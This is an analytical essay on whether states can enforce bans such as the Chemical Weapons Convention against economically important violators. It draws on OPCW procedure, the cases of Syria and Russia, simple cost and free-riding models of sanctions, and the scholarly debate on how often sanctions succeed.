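# Enforcing international bans on dangerous capabilities against economically important states

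## What a ban is and what enforcing it requires

An international ban on a dangerous capability forbids states to develop, possess, transfer or use it. The best-known examples are the bans on chemical and biological weapons. No police force enforces these bans, so other states have to enforce them by penalizing a violator or denying it the means to continue, both to make it stop and to deter others. The governments that do this often buy the violator's oil or sell into its market. An economically important state is one whose trade, supplies or market others can replace only slowly or at high cost. Such a state might therefore break a ban and face little penalty.

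Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from chemical weapons, because states have banned them for more than a century and have broken the bans often enough to leave a record. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because the United States and China lead the field and are also the world's two largest economies. Any limit on what states may do with AI would have to be enforceable against them.

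### Bans on use, possession and supply

The earliest rules covered only use, and they covered it narrowly. Joyce (2014), in *Dulce et Decorum*, describes a Hague declaration of 1899 that forbade the use of projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915, German troops at Ypres used no projectiles to spread chlorine; they released it from cylinders and let the wind carry it. Later gas shells also carried an explosive charge, so spreading gas was not their sole object.

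The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed those loopholes by prohibiting "the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", along with similar liquids, materials and devices. It left states free to make and store these weapons, and many ratified it with reservations that kept their right to retaliate with gas. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators of the later treaty, concludes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that these reservations largely reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use gas first. *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (Masterson, 2021) points out that the Protocol also applied only to wars between states and had no verification, meaning no agreed way to collect evidence on whether states were complying.

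A ban on possession goes further, because it lets other states object before anyone has died. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, both work this way. The biological treaty has no organisation of its own, only a support unit with five core staff, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*. The CWC has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with 193 member states and its own inspectors. The OPCW (2023) reported that by July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that its members had declared. Declarations can be incomplete, however, as Syria's was.

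The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also defines its subject by purpose. A toxic chemical, meaning one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. A water plant can therefore use chlorine legally even though putting it in a bomb is illegal, and police can use riot control agents such as CS tear gas, which are forbidden as a method of warfare. This definition stops states from escaping the ban by inventing a new compound, but it also means that finding a dual-use chemical proves little. An investigator has to show what somebody did with it or meant to do with it.

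Agreements to restrict supply differ from bans because the buyer promises nothing and so can't be in breach. Members of the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting governments, for example, coordinate their licensing of chemicals and equipment that could be used to make weapons, and can refuse to sell them.

### Four steps from violation to penalty

Before a violator faces any penalty, somebody has to detect the violation and establish who committed it, and governments have to decide to respond and then carry out the response. Enforcement can fail at any of these steps.

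Detection failed for years in Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the CWC in 2013 and declared 26 sites connected with its chemical weapons. After Assad's fall, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved (United Nations, *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). Inspectors had long suspected that the declaration was incomplete, and in 2023 the OPCW's staff still had concerns about undeclared stocks, according to SIPRI's *Chemical, biological and health security threats*. But their suspicions didn't get them access, and they found the hidden munitions only after a new government let them look.

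In Ukraine, the obstacle to enforcement is attribution, which means showing which state or person was responsible. A Ukrainian national investigation concluded in November 2026 that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain praised the report, noted that OPCW staff had endorsed its methodology, and called for the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. This call matters because Ukraine is a party to the war, and governments that would rather not act can always discount one belligerent's finding about the other.

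Even after investigators reliably identify who broke a ban, states must still decide whether to penalise the violator. By the end of 2017, a joint team of the UN and the OPCW had attributed four chemical attacks to the Syrian government, but the OPCW's members didn't use their treaty power to penalise Syria until April 2021.

In the best-known early case, states failed to carry enforcement through. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, imposed trade sanctions on Italy in 1935 for invading Ethiopia, but left oil off the list. Italy used poison gas during the campaign, although it had ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1928. The League lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had taken the country.

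A violator's trade probably matters most at the last two steps, because that is where other governments start to face economic losses. Finding a shell fragment does no economic harm to a country that imports the violator's oil, but giving up that oil does.

### Who may act

The OPCW has three organs. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors and gathers facts. The Executive Council, with 41 member states, handles day-to-day compliance. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, is the highest authority.

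*Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the voting rules. The Council decides matters of substance by two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, so 14 states can block a decision. The Conference first seeks consensus, waits 24 hours if it finds none, and then decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. Council seats are allocated by region, but within the regions 16 of the 41 go, "as a rule", to the states with the largest chemical industries. Economic weight therefore improves a state's chances of sitting on the body that judges it, though Russia has failed to get a seat despite this advantage.

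Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the Council has doubts about a member's compliance, it consults that state and may ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, Article XII allows the Conference to suspend its rights and privileges on the Council's recommendation. The Conference may also recommend collective measures to the members where a prohibited activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose. In especially grave cases, it must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

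Syria went through most of this. In July 2020 the Council gave it 90 days to declare what it had left out, and Syria missed the deadline. The Conference then suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran were among those against. Newsday noted that no member had received that penalty before. In November 2023 the Conference recommended collective measures, also for the first time, asking members to stop transferring certain precursors, equipment and technology to Syria.

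These powers are limited. Article VIII bars the Conference from expelling a member. The Conference can recommend that states stop trading but can't order them to, and each government acts under its own laws. The treaty is also vague about who decides that a violation has occurred. Trapp recalls that some negotiators wanted the Council to judge, while others insisted that each state should judge for itself.

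Binding measures have to come from the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, and it can authorise force. It has imposed such sanctions on Iraq and North Korea. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each hold a veto, which Russia used in 2017 to end the mandate of the joint team investigating Syria. The Council therefore can't impose measures on any of these five states, which include the world's two largest economies, or on a client state that one of them chooses to protect.

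Most enforcement against large states has to come from other states acting alone or in groups. Within the limits of their other treaty commitments, these states can stop buying from a violator or freeze its officials' bank accounts without anyone's permission. But they bear the cost themselves, while states that stay out keep their trade and still get whatever protection the ban gives.

### The tools

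Comprehensive sanctions restrict most trade and finance with a whole country. The UN imposed them on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. They led to a humanitarian catastrophe, and governments have looked for narrower measures since.

Targeted sanctions freeze the assets of named people and organisations, bar the people from travelling, and forbid others to deal with them. The European Union's chemical weapons regime covers 31 people and six organisations, and in October 2026 the EU extended the regime's legal framework to 2031, according to Інше ТВ's *ЄС продовжив санкційний механізм щодо застосування хімічної зброї до 2031 року* (2026). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium also counts measures against a whole industry as targeted. This is a very broad use of the term, since a ban on a country's oil exports can do far more harm than sanctions on individual officers.

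Secondary sanctions penalize third parties that keep doing business with a sanctioned state or firm. A bank in a neutral country, for example, has to choose between doing business with the sanctioned party and keeping access to the sanctioning state's market. The threat works only if losing that market would hurt the bank more, so the enforcer benefits from being economically important itself.

Export controls are licensing rules that deny a state specific goods or technology. For chemicals, VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* recommends that governments license transfers, cover dual-use equipment and software as well as the substances, and be able to prosecute offenders. Export controls are one of the cheaper tools because the exporter gives up only the sales it refuses, but they do little against a state that can make the goods itself.

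Norm pressure means condemnation, exclusion from institutions and loss of standing. Russia's exclusion from the OPCW's Executive Council is an example, and it did not interrupt any country's trade. Russia lost its seat in 2023 by a single vote. It tried again in November 2026 and received 46 votes, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia's envoy complained in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* that states with shared military interests now held over a third of the seats (enough to block a decision under the two-thirds rule).

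Criminal prosecution targets individuals, so a state can continue the banned activity even after one of its officers is convicted abroad. *Clear and Present Danger*, a law journal article, proposed prosecution as a supplement to sanctions and force, and the statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of poison gas as a war crime. The International Peace Institute (2017) explained that OPCW teams collect the evidence needed to establish a breach of the treaty, but not the additional proof that a war crimes case requires. Trapp also warns that prosecutions may blur the difference between a person's guilt and a state's responsibility.

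Force is the last tool for enforcing a ban, and it is hardly an option against a nuclear-armed state. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States had neither justification when it fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, after a sarin attack, and lawyers still dispute whether the strike was legal.

### Stopping, deterring and upholding

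People who argue about whether a response to a violation "worked" often have different aims in mind. A response can aim to stop the violator, to deter other states from doing the same, or to uphold the rule, so that states keep treating the act as forbidden even after a violation.

The suspension of Syria's rights did not make Assad's government give up its hidden munitions, which it kept until rebels drove it out in 2024. But the suspension did support the ban, because it put 87 states on record that a member that uses chemical weapons forfeits its rights, and it set terms for restoring them. The new Syrian government amended the old declaration, opened sites to inspectors and took the first steps towards destroying what they found. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus (Taha, 2026), using authority the Conference had delegated to it (OPCW, 2025).

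Deterrence is the hardest of the aims to assess, because no one can observe attacks that never happened. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain claims that unchallenged Russian violations erode the norm and embolden others, and it sees this effect in rising allegations of chemical weapons use elsewhere. That may well be right, but Britain is a party to the dispute, and allegations can also rise because there are more wars or more cameras.

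It is too easy for a government to claim that it upheld a ban, since it can say so after issuing only a stern statement. Masterson's stricter test measures a norm first by whether states refrain from using the weapons and then by how severely others respond when one does. By that test, the response to the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, was strong. Syria hadn't yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Geneva Protocol didn't clearly apply to civil wars, yet a threat of American force and a deal with Russia pushed Syria into giving up its declared arsenal. The response to the chlorine attacks that began in 2014 was weak, even though the convention fully bound Syria by then.

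## Why economic importance might protect a violator

Syria sold little that other countries needed, so the weak response to its chlorine attacks must have had causes other than economic importance. When the violator is a major supplier or market, the cost of sanctions gives other governments an additional reason to hold back. It is less clear how often that reason is decisive, because the trade that makes sanctions expensive for those governments also gives them leverage over the violator.

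### What makes a state economically important

A state's economic importance consists of the size of its economy, how hard the state is to replace, how much its exports affect world prices, and its ability to retaliate.

Size matters mostly because foreign firms lose many customers if their governments cut off a large economy. How hard a country is to replace depends on what it trades. An importer that stops buying one country's wheat can usually find another seller within weeks, but replacing minerals or chips may require a new mine or factory, which takes years to build. Prices can rise even for countries that never traded with the violator, since every importer pays more when a big oil exporter ships less. The violator can also retaliate, for example by restricting exports of a key material, as China has done with rare earths.

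A state's importance as a supplier doesn't always match the size of its economy. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accounts for well under 1% of the world's economic output but mines more than half of the world's cobalt, a metal used in many batteries. A much larger economy that exports clothing and furniture is easier to replace as a supplier, since dozens of other countries make the same things.

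Economic importance also shrinks with time. Customers who can't replace a supplier this winter may be able to in five years, after signing other contracts and building other plants. A violator's protection may therefore depend on how long its opponents are willing to wait.

### The argument for protection

The argument that important states can break a ban safely goes like this:

1. A ban binds a state only if other states punish violations.
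2. The more important the violator, the more it costs other states to punish it.
3. Each state does better by leaving that cost to the others.
4. So economically important violators escape punishment, and the ban doesn't bind them.

The conclusion might be false even if the first three claims are true. Governments sometimes accept large losses, and a state that would prefer to leave enforcement to others may still act if it knows that the ban won't be enforced without it.

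### Compliance without punishment

Well-known critics reject the claim that a ban binds only if states punish violations. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states tend to keep their treaties, and that sanctions have little to do with it. They reasoned that governments can't constantly reassess whether every treaty serves their interests, so officials follow the rule once it exists. A state can also shape a treaty's terms during negotiation and needn't join one that goes against its interests. Finally, officials feel obliged to obey the law, much as citizens do.

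In this view, which political scientists call "managerial", most breaches aren't deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, or the government may lack the money, expertise or time to carry it out. The remedy is to settle what the rule means, offer help, and keep asking the state to justify itself until it has to comply or break the rule openly.

Chayes and Chayes illustrate this with a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The American–Soviet treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space. The United States kept raising the matter until the Soviets admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar. But the United States had also made progress on further arms control depend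 on the issue, so the Soviet Union stood to lose something by refusing, which looks a lot like a penalty even though no trade was at stake.

The managerial view is also fairly modest. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, and they offer the tendency to comply as a useful working assumption. They also make an exception for "egregious" violations, which would surely include gassing civilians, and accept that coercion may have a place in those cases.

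In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that a high rate of compliance doesn't show that enforcement is unimportant, because states choose which treaties to sign. They compared states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals to budget cuts. The orchestra may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music. Likewise, states that can't enforce a demanding treaty may sign and keep an undemanding one. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

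Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. They model two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. Each country can gain for a while by cheating, and the only deterrent is that the other will raise its own tariffs for some number of periods. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the numbers they chose, even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

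The two sides also disagree about why oil tankers stopped polluting the sea. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and tankers discharged many times the limit. In 1978 the responsible agency began to require separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and nearly all owners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that shipping authorities could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. Both explanations are probably right, because ports can only detain a ship if inspectors can spot the violation, and inspections give owners little reason to comply if no penalty can follow.

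The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a 1998 review of explanations for compliance, Simmons noted that scholars who emphasise norms hardly rule out coercion, and that some leading realists (who explain state behaviour by power and interest) accept that compliance is widespread. Downs and colleagues even think that new ideas, technology, prices and political change have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but they object that governments don't know how to produce such changes on purpose.

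Most governments have no plans to use chemical weapons, so they give up almost nothing by accepting a ban and would comply even if nobody enforced it. But a government that is losing a civil war and believes chlorine would clear a besieged district would have to give up a great deal. The claim that states obey a ban only under threat of punishment is therefore false for most states, but plausible for the few that want to break it.

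### What sanctions cost the states that impose them

A government that is considering sanctions has to compare what they might achieve with what they would cost. In the simplest version, it imposes them if

pB > C + R

where p is the chance that the sanctions succeed, B is what success is worth to that government, C is the cost of the lost trade, and R is the cost of the violator's retaliation. Suppose success is worth 10 and has a 40% chance, so the expected benefit is 4. If the lost trade costs 2 and retaliation costs 1, sanctions are worth imposing. If the violator can credibly threaten retaliation that costs 3, they aren't.

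This supports the claim that important violators are more expensive to punish. C is higher when the violator has a large market or is a supplier that is hard to replace, and R is higher when it has the power to retaliate. If its exports affect world prices, p can also be lower, because sanctions on those exports may hurt it less than intended or even help it.

Suppose sanctions reduce the volume of a violator's oil exports by 10%, and the shortage raises the price by 15%. The violator's revenue then rises by 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035), and its customers pay the difference. With a 10% fall in volume, revenue rises whenever the price goes up by more than about 11% (1 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11).

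A 15% price increase is possible, but only under unusual conditions. If the violator supplies a tenth of the world's oil, a 10% fall in its exports removes only 1% of world supply. For that to raise the price by 15%, buyers would have to respond to the higher price by buying only 1% less, and other producers would need to have no spare oil to sell. This might happen for a few weeks when buyers are nervous, but it would be hard to sustain for years. The violator may also receive less than the world price, because its remaining customers can demand a discount, as buyers of Russian oil did after 2022. And while restricting the violator's exports might raise its income in this way, refusing to sell it machinery would not.

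The benefit of success, B, may also grow with the violator's importance. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a treaty can survive a good deal of cheating but might collapse after an egregious violation by a major player, so other states may care more about stopping such a player. Governments can treat a minor state's unpunished use of nerve gas as an exception, but that is harder when the violator is one of the world's largest economies. If so, whether punishing an important state is worthwhile depends on whether B increases faster than C and R.

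Domestic politics probably favours inaction, though. The benefit of preserving a ban is spread over everyone and many years, while the cost of sanctions falls on particular companies that know what they are losing and can lobby against them. Downs and colleagues describe something similar in trade policy, where they blame most rule violations on the demands of domestic interest groups.

The inequality leaves out that a government may impose sanctions to uphold the rule, or to show its voters that it did something, even if it expects the violator to carry on. Sanctions can therefore benefit the government even when p is close to zero, so governments may impose them more often than the inequality implies. They will also tend to choose sanctions that cost their own economies little, since sanctions can serve these purposes without hurting the violator.

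### Leaving the cost to others

The inequality assumes a government acts alone. In a group, each member's decision depends on how much its participation improves the chance of success. If the sanctions will work without a member, or will fail even with it, joining brings that member only losses.

Suppose sanctions against a violator succeed only if at least eight of ten states join. If they succeed, each of the ten gains 3, including those that stay out, because all benefit from the ban. Each state that joins loses 1.

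If exactly eight states join, each of them gets 3 − 1 = 2. If one leaves, only seven remain, so the sanctions fail and the state that left gets nothing. The two states outside get 3 without joining, so they have no reason to join. Eight joining is therefore stable, meaning that no state can do better by changing its choice alone. It is also stable for no state to join, because a single state that joined would lose 1 and achieve nothing.

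Now suppose the violator is more economically important, so that joining costs 3.5. Each member of a group of eight gets 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and does better by leaving, so nobody joins. But the ten states together would have gained from sanctions by eight of them, because the total benefit is 10 × 3 = 30 and the total cost is 8 × 3.5 = 28.

There are two ways to make eight joining stable again. One is for the two outsiders to compensate the members. Each member needs slightly more than 0.5, so all eight together need slightly more than 4. If the outsiders pay 2.4 each, every member receives 0.6 and ends up 0.1 ahead, while each outsider keeps 0.6 of its benefit of 3. Paying the full amount alone would cost an outsider more than the 3 it gains from success, so neither can rely on the other to do so.

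Alternatively, somebody can penalise states that don't join. With a penalty of 0.6, a member gets −0.6 if it leaves and −0.5 if it stays, so it stays. Any penalty above 0.5 has this effect. The following table shows what a state gets from each choice.

| | In a group of eight | After leaving that group | Joining alone | Staying out when nobody joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining costs 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
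| Joining costs 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Cost 3.5, compensation 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.9 | 0 |
| Cost 3.5, penalty 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −3.5 | −0.6 |

In every row, the outcome in which no state joins remains stable. With compensation, a state that joins alone still loses 2.9. With the penalty, it loses 3.5 by joining and only 0.6 by staying out. Compensation and small penalties can keep an existing group together but don't get one started. A penalty above 3.5 would, because each state would then prefer to join whatever the others did. Without a penalty that large, states also need a way to join together, such as a pledge that takes effect only once eight of them have signed it, so that a lone signatory loses nothing.

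Compensated members gain from the sanctions, but members that join to avoid a penalty still lose 0.5 each and would be better off if both the sanctions and the penalty disappeared. A group held together by a penalty would probably look for exemptions and break up as soon as the penalty looked doubtful.

Chayes and Chayes think scholars have overestimated free riding. They cite the economist Mancur Olson, who recognised that a group of states will keep providing a common benefit, whatever other states do, if it is worth more to them than it costs them. The eight states meet this condition when joining costs 1 but not when it costs 3.5, and a violator can raise the cost to that level by being hard to replace or by threatening to retaliate. Whether free riding ruins enforcement therefore depends on how each participant's cost compares with its own gain.

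Real states are also far less equal than these ten. If one state values the ban at 30 and the others at 1, it may do most of the enforcement itself while the rest free ride. The ban then depends on that state's politics and on that state not being the violator.

### What sanctions cost the violator

Sanctions that governments do impose can still fail. The violator yields if

S(1 − d) > V

where S is what the sanctions would cost it if it couldn't replace any of the lost trade, d is the share of that loss it avoids through trade diversion (replacing the lost trade with trade with states that didn't join), and V is what continuing the violation is worth to it. If S is 10 and the violator replaces 60% of the loss, the remaining cost is 4. If the violation is worth 5, it carries on. If it can replace only 40%, the cost is 6 and it gives in.

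Downs and colleagues reach a similar rule for trade treaties, where the punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefited it, regardless of the harm to everyone else. For chemical weapons, this means that a penalty that seems proportionate to the suffering may still be too small if the government thinks gas is keeping it in power. S also includes only the harm that the people in charge experience, which can be much smaller than the harm to the population.

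Deterrence requires an even higher cost, because a government planning a violation may expect to avoid sanctions. If it thinks the chance of sanctions is one half, the cost after trade diversion has to be more than twice V to deter it.

However, V is sometimes small, and then even a very important state may yield. In 1989 Japan had the world's second-largest economy and was a major importer of ivory when the members of the treaty on endangered species voted to ban the trade. The treaty allowed Japan to opt out, but Chayes and Chayes recount that the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other members signaled that Japan would not host their next meeting if it did. Japan accepted the ban. This is one case, and giving up ivory is much easier than giving up a weapon in the middle of a war, but it shows that economic importance alone doesn't make a state immune to pressure.

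The second inequality also leads to an objection to the whole argument for protection. The trade that makes a state important to others also makes it dependent on them. A country that sells a lot to the states imposing sanctions has a large S.

The question is then who depends more on whom. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this in a 1945 book on foreign trade and national power, using Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. Germany bought a large part of those countries' exports, but each of them accounted for only a small part of Germany's trade. Germany had influence over them because they would have struggled to replace the German market, while it could have managed without any one of them.

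A bloc can depend heavily on a violator's exports even when they are small relative to its economy. For example, a violator with an output of 500 might sell goods worth 100 to a bloc with an output of 10,000. These sales equal a fifth of the violator's output but only 1% of the bloc's. If the goods are natural gas that the bloc's factories can't run without, losing them could reduce the bloc's output by far more than 1%.

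In 1977, the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a disruption hurts a state before it changes its policies in response, while vulnerability is how much the disruption still hurts after the state has adapted. A country that imports all its oil from one supplier is very sensitive to an interruption, but it isn't very vulnerable if it can switch to another supplier within a month. For long sanctions, the relevant comparison is between the two sides' vulnerability.

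The type of good can affect this comparison. Tankers can carry oil to almost any port, so buyers can find other sellers, but a violator can also find other buyers, which makes d high. Pipeline gas is difficult for either side to redirect. A bloc that stops buying it bears a high cost, but so does the violator, which may have no other way to sell it.

A state doesn't necessarily gain political influence over a trading partner that clearly needs the trade more, according to *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (2009). The stronger side can use its advantage to get a better price or a political concession. It gets the concession only if trading economic gains for it leaves both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. For example, a bloc that could force a violator to sell its oil cheaply could instead ask it to stop using poison gas. If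 the weapon is worth more to the violator than ending its use is worth to the bloc, both may prefer the cheap oil. Buyers outside the sanctions can also bargain for cheap oil, and they have even less reason to ask the violator to stop using the gas.

### Control of network hubs

A state that controls the hubs of economic networks can interrupt more than its own trade with another state. Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish this power from the power of a large market and the power that comes from bilateral dependence, and they call its use "weaponized interdependence". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

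Banks, for instance, send each other payment instructions through a messaging service called SWIFT. The service becomes more useful to each bank as more banks join, so nearly all of them use it, and a rival would have to persuade many banks to switch at once. Farrell and Newman argue that networks like this tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that most of the important hubs are in advanced industrial economies, especially the United States. Businesses built these networks to save money, but governments with legal authority over the hubs can use them for other purposes.

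One such use is surveillance, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. A government that can make the hub hand over its records learns who is paying whom. This could help enforce a ban before anyone imposes a sanction, for example by revealing who bought a shipment of precursor chemicals. The other use is the chokepoint effect, in which the government cuts a state or company off from the hub.

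A state that controls a hub can also solve the problem of the ten states. When Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, he restored American sanctions. Many of them were secondary sanctions on foreign companies, including some with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister objected that the United States was not the world's "economic policeman", but many European firms left Iran anyway to keep their access to American finance. In terms of the example, the United States penalized non-joiners heavily enough that their governments' opinions made little difference.

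The government has this power only if it has the legal means to use the hub. Farrell and Newman find that the United States could gather information from the internet's central companies but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. In financial messaging, it could gather information and cut countries off only as long as its allies agreed. Farrell and Newman also exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers, because these have no hub to control. A government can still obstruct payment for a cargo of oil, but the oil can go by another route.

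Farrell and Newman expect these networks to be hard to change in the short and medium term but leave open what happens later. Each use of a chokepoint gives other states a reason to build an alternative, and a large economy can do this more easily than a small one. Other states also can't use hub power against the state that holds it. If the United States were the violator, other countries couldn't cut it off from a dollar system that runs through its own banks.

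### How much trade protects a violator

Trade with a violator makes sanctions both more expensive and more effective, so more trade may not mean more protection. An example with invented numbers helps separate the two effects.

Suppose all the states that might impose sanctions act as a single bloc, and trade with the violator is worth t to the bloc. If the bloc stops this trade, the violator loses 3t because it depends more on the trade, but it avoids half of this loss by trading with others. The violation is worth 6 to the violator, stopping the violation is worth 10 to the bloc, and there is no retaliation.

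The violator yields if 1.5t is more than 6, that is, if t is above 4. The bloc is willing to impose sanctions if t is below 10. Sanctions therefore work when trade is worth between 4 and 10. Above 10, the violator would yield to sanctions, but the bloc won't impose them. This is the case the argument for protection describes. Below 4, the bloc loses little by imposing sanctions, but the violator ignores them because the bloc has too little trade to withdraw. A state that trades little with the bloc can therefore be as safe from its sanctions as one whose trade the bloc can't do without.

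Now suppose the violator can retaliate, causing the bloc a loss of 3, and can avoid three-quarters of its own loss by diverting trade to other customers. It yields only if 0.75t is more than 6, which requires t to be above 8. The bloc is willing to act only if t + 3 is less than 10, which requires t to be below 7. No amount of trade meets both requirements, so sanctions fail against this violator however much it trades. In this example, retaliation and trade diversion protect the violator more than its volume of trade.

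These numbers are based on the assumption that the bloc must stop all its trade with the violator or none of it. Governments can be more selective. They can keep buying the oil they need and refuse to sell the machine parts that the violator can't get elsewhere, so they lose much less for each unit of damage they do. They can also impose targeted sanctions on the people who ordered the attack, which cost the bloc almost nothing. But a measure chosen because it is cheap may leave the violator's main source of income intact.

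## How economic sanctions work and how often they succeed

Whether sanctions are worth their cost depends partly on how likely they are to succeed. Researchers have estimated this likelihood from hundreds of past cases, with results ranging from less than 5% to more than 50%. They disagree mostly about what counts as success and how much of it to credit to the sanctions.

### Four ways sanctions can work

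Sanctions can change a leadership's decision by making a policy do the people in charge more harm than good. They may hurt the leaders directly, or they may reduce the income of the population, which then demands a concession or overthrows its rulers. To show that sanctions worked, a researcher has to find a concession that followed the sanctions, or the threat of them, and rule out other explanations. The best evidence is a record of what the leaders said to each other at the time. Without such a record, timing can help. If a government held out under sanctions for years and gave in a week after a military threat, the military threat is probably the reason.

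Sanctions can also drain a government's resources, so that it has to scale back what it was doing even if it never changes its mind. Pape calls this economic warfare in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He would measure its effect by military production, whereas he measures coercive pressure by the loss of national output. The Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War had both purposes. Pape thinks it succeeded as economic warfare, because it contributed to Germany's defeat, but failed as coercion, because the German government gave up only when its military position was hopeless.

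If a government can afford a weapon but can't make every part, an embargo on particular goods, such as the corrosion-resistant vessels used to make nerve agents, can stop or delay the programme. If the embargo is working, production should stall, fall in quality or become much more expensive. But targets often find substitutes. Pape gives the example of Britain, which depended more on imported food in each world war than in the Napoleonic Wars, yet survived every blockade because its ability to cope with shortages had grown faster than its dependence on imports.

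Finally, governments can use sanctions as a signal, either to warn the target that force may follow or to warn other governments that they would be punished for the same violation. Sanctions that hurt the sender's own economy are more believable signals, since a government that is bluffing has less reason to accept the losses. To show that a signal worked, a researcher would need evidence that a recipient changed their plans, and such evidence is rare outside archives.

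The political scientist David Baldwin argued that sanctions partly succeed if they harm a target that refuses to comply. Pape objects that by this standard no sanction could fail. That is a good reason not to use Baldwin's standard to judge whether coercion worked, but the harm to a violator still matters for deterrence.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). They studied 174 cases from 1914 to 2000 and split some by goal or phase, which gave them 204 observations. They scored each from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state achieved its goal and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the scores. A product of 9 or more counts as a success, so both scores must be at least 3. If a state got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions made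 only a minor contribution (2), the sanctions count as a failure.

By this rule, sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 observations, or 34%. The rate was 51% for modest goals, such as the release of a political prisoner, about 30% for changing a regime, weakening a military or forcing another major policy change, and 21% for stopping minor military adventures. The rule is fairly generous, because a score of 9 means that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the state only partly achieved.

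Pape re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sanctioning state demanded, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more credible reason to concede. Only five of the 40 met these criteria. Pape attributed 18 of the others to force, found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as commercial disputes and thought three were impossible to decide. That gives a success rate below 5%, or 6% excluding 30 cases that he thought didn't belong in the study.

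Rhodesia shows how the two counts can differ so much. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions on its white minority government in 1965, and white rule ended in 1979. Hufbauer and his co-authors count this as a success for sanctions. Pape credits the guerrilla war, because the sanctions did little damage for ten years and the government sought terms only after the guerrillas had gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid. Both could be right, since sanctions may make a war harder for a government to pay for.

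Three of the five successes that Pape accepted were over what he calls trivial issues, such as where Canada put its embassy in Israel. In the fourth, Nepal agreed not to buy weapons from China after India had partly closed the border. The fifth, the most relevant to weapons bans, came in the mid-1970s, when the United States and Canada pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for bombs. South Korea canceled the purchase, but Pape found the reasons unclear and credited sanctions only because he had no firm documentation of another cause.

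Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that their study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Which question is more useful depends on what else the sanctioning state can do. Hufbauer's figure is the better guide for a state that can also threaten force, because that state needs to know whether sanctions add anything. Against a nuclear-armed power, a state may have little except sanctions, so Pape's question of whether sanctions caused the outcome is more relevant.

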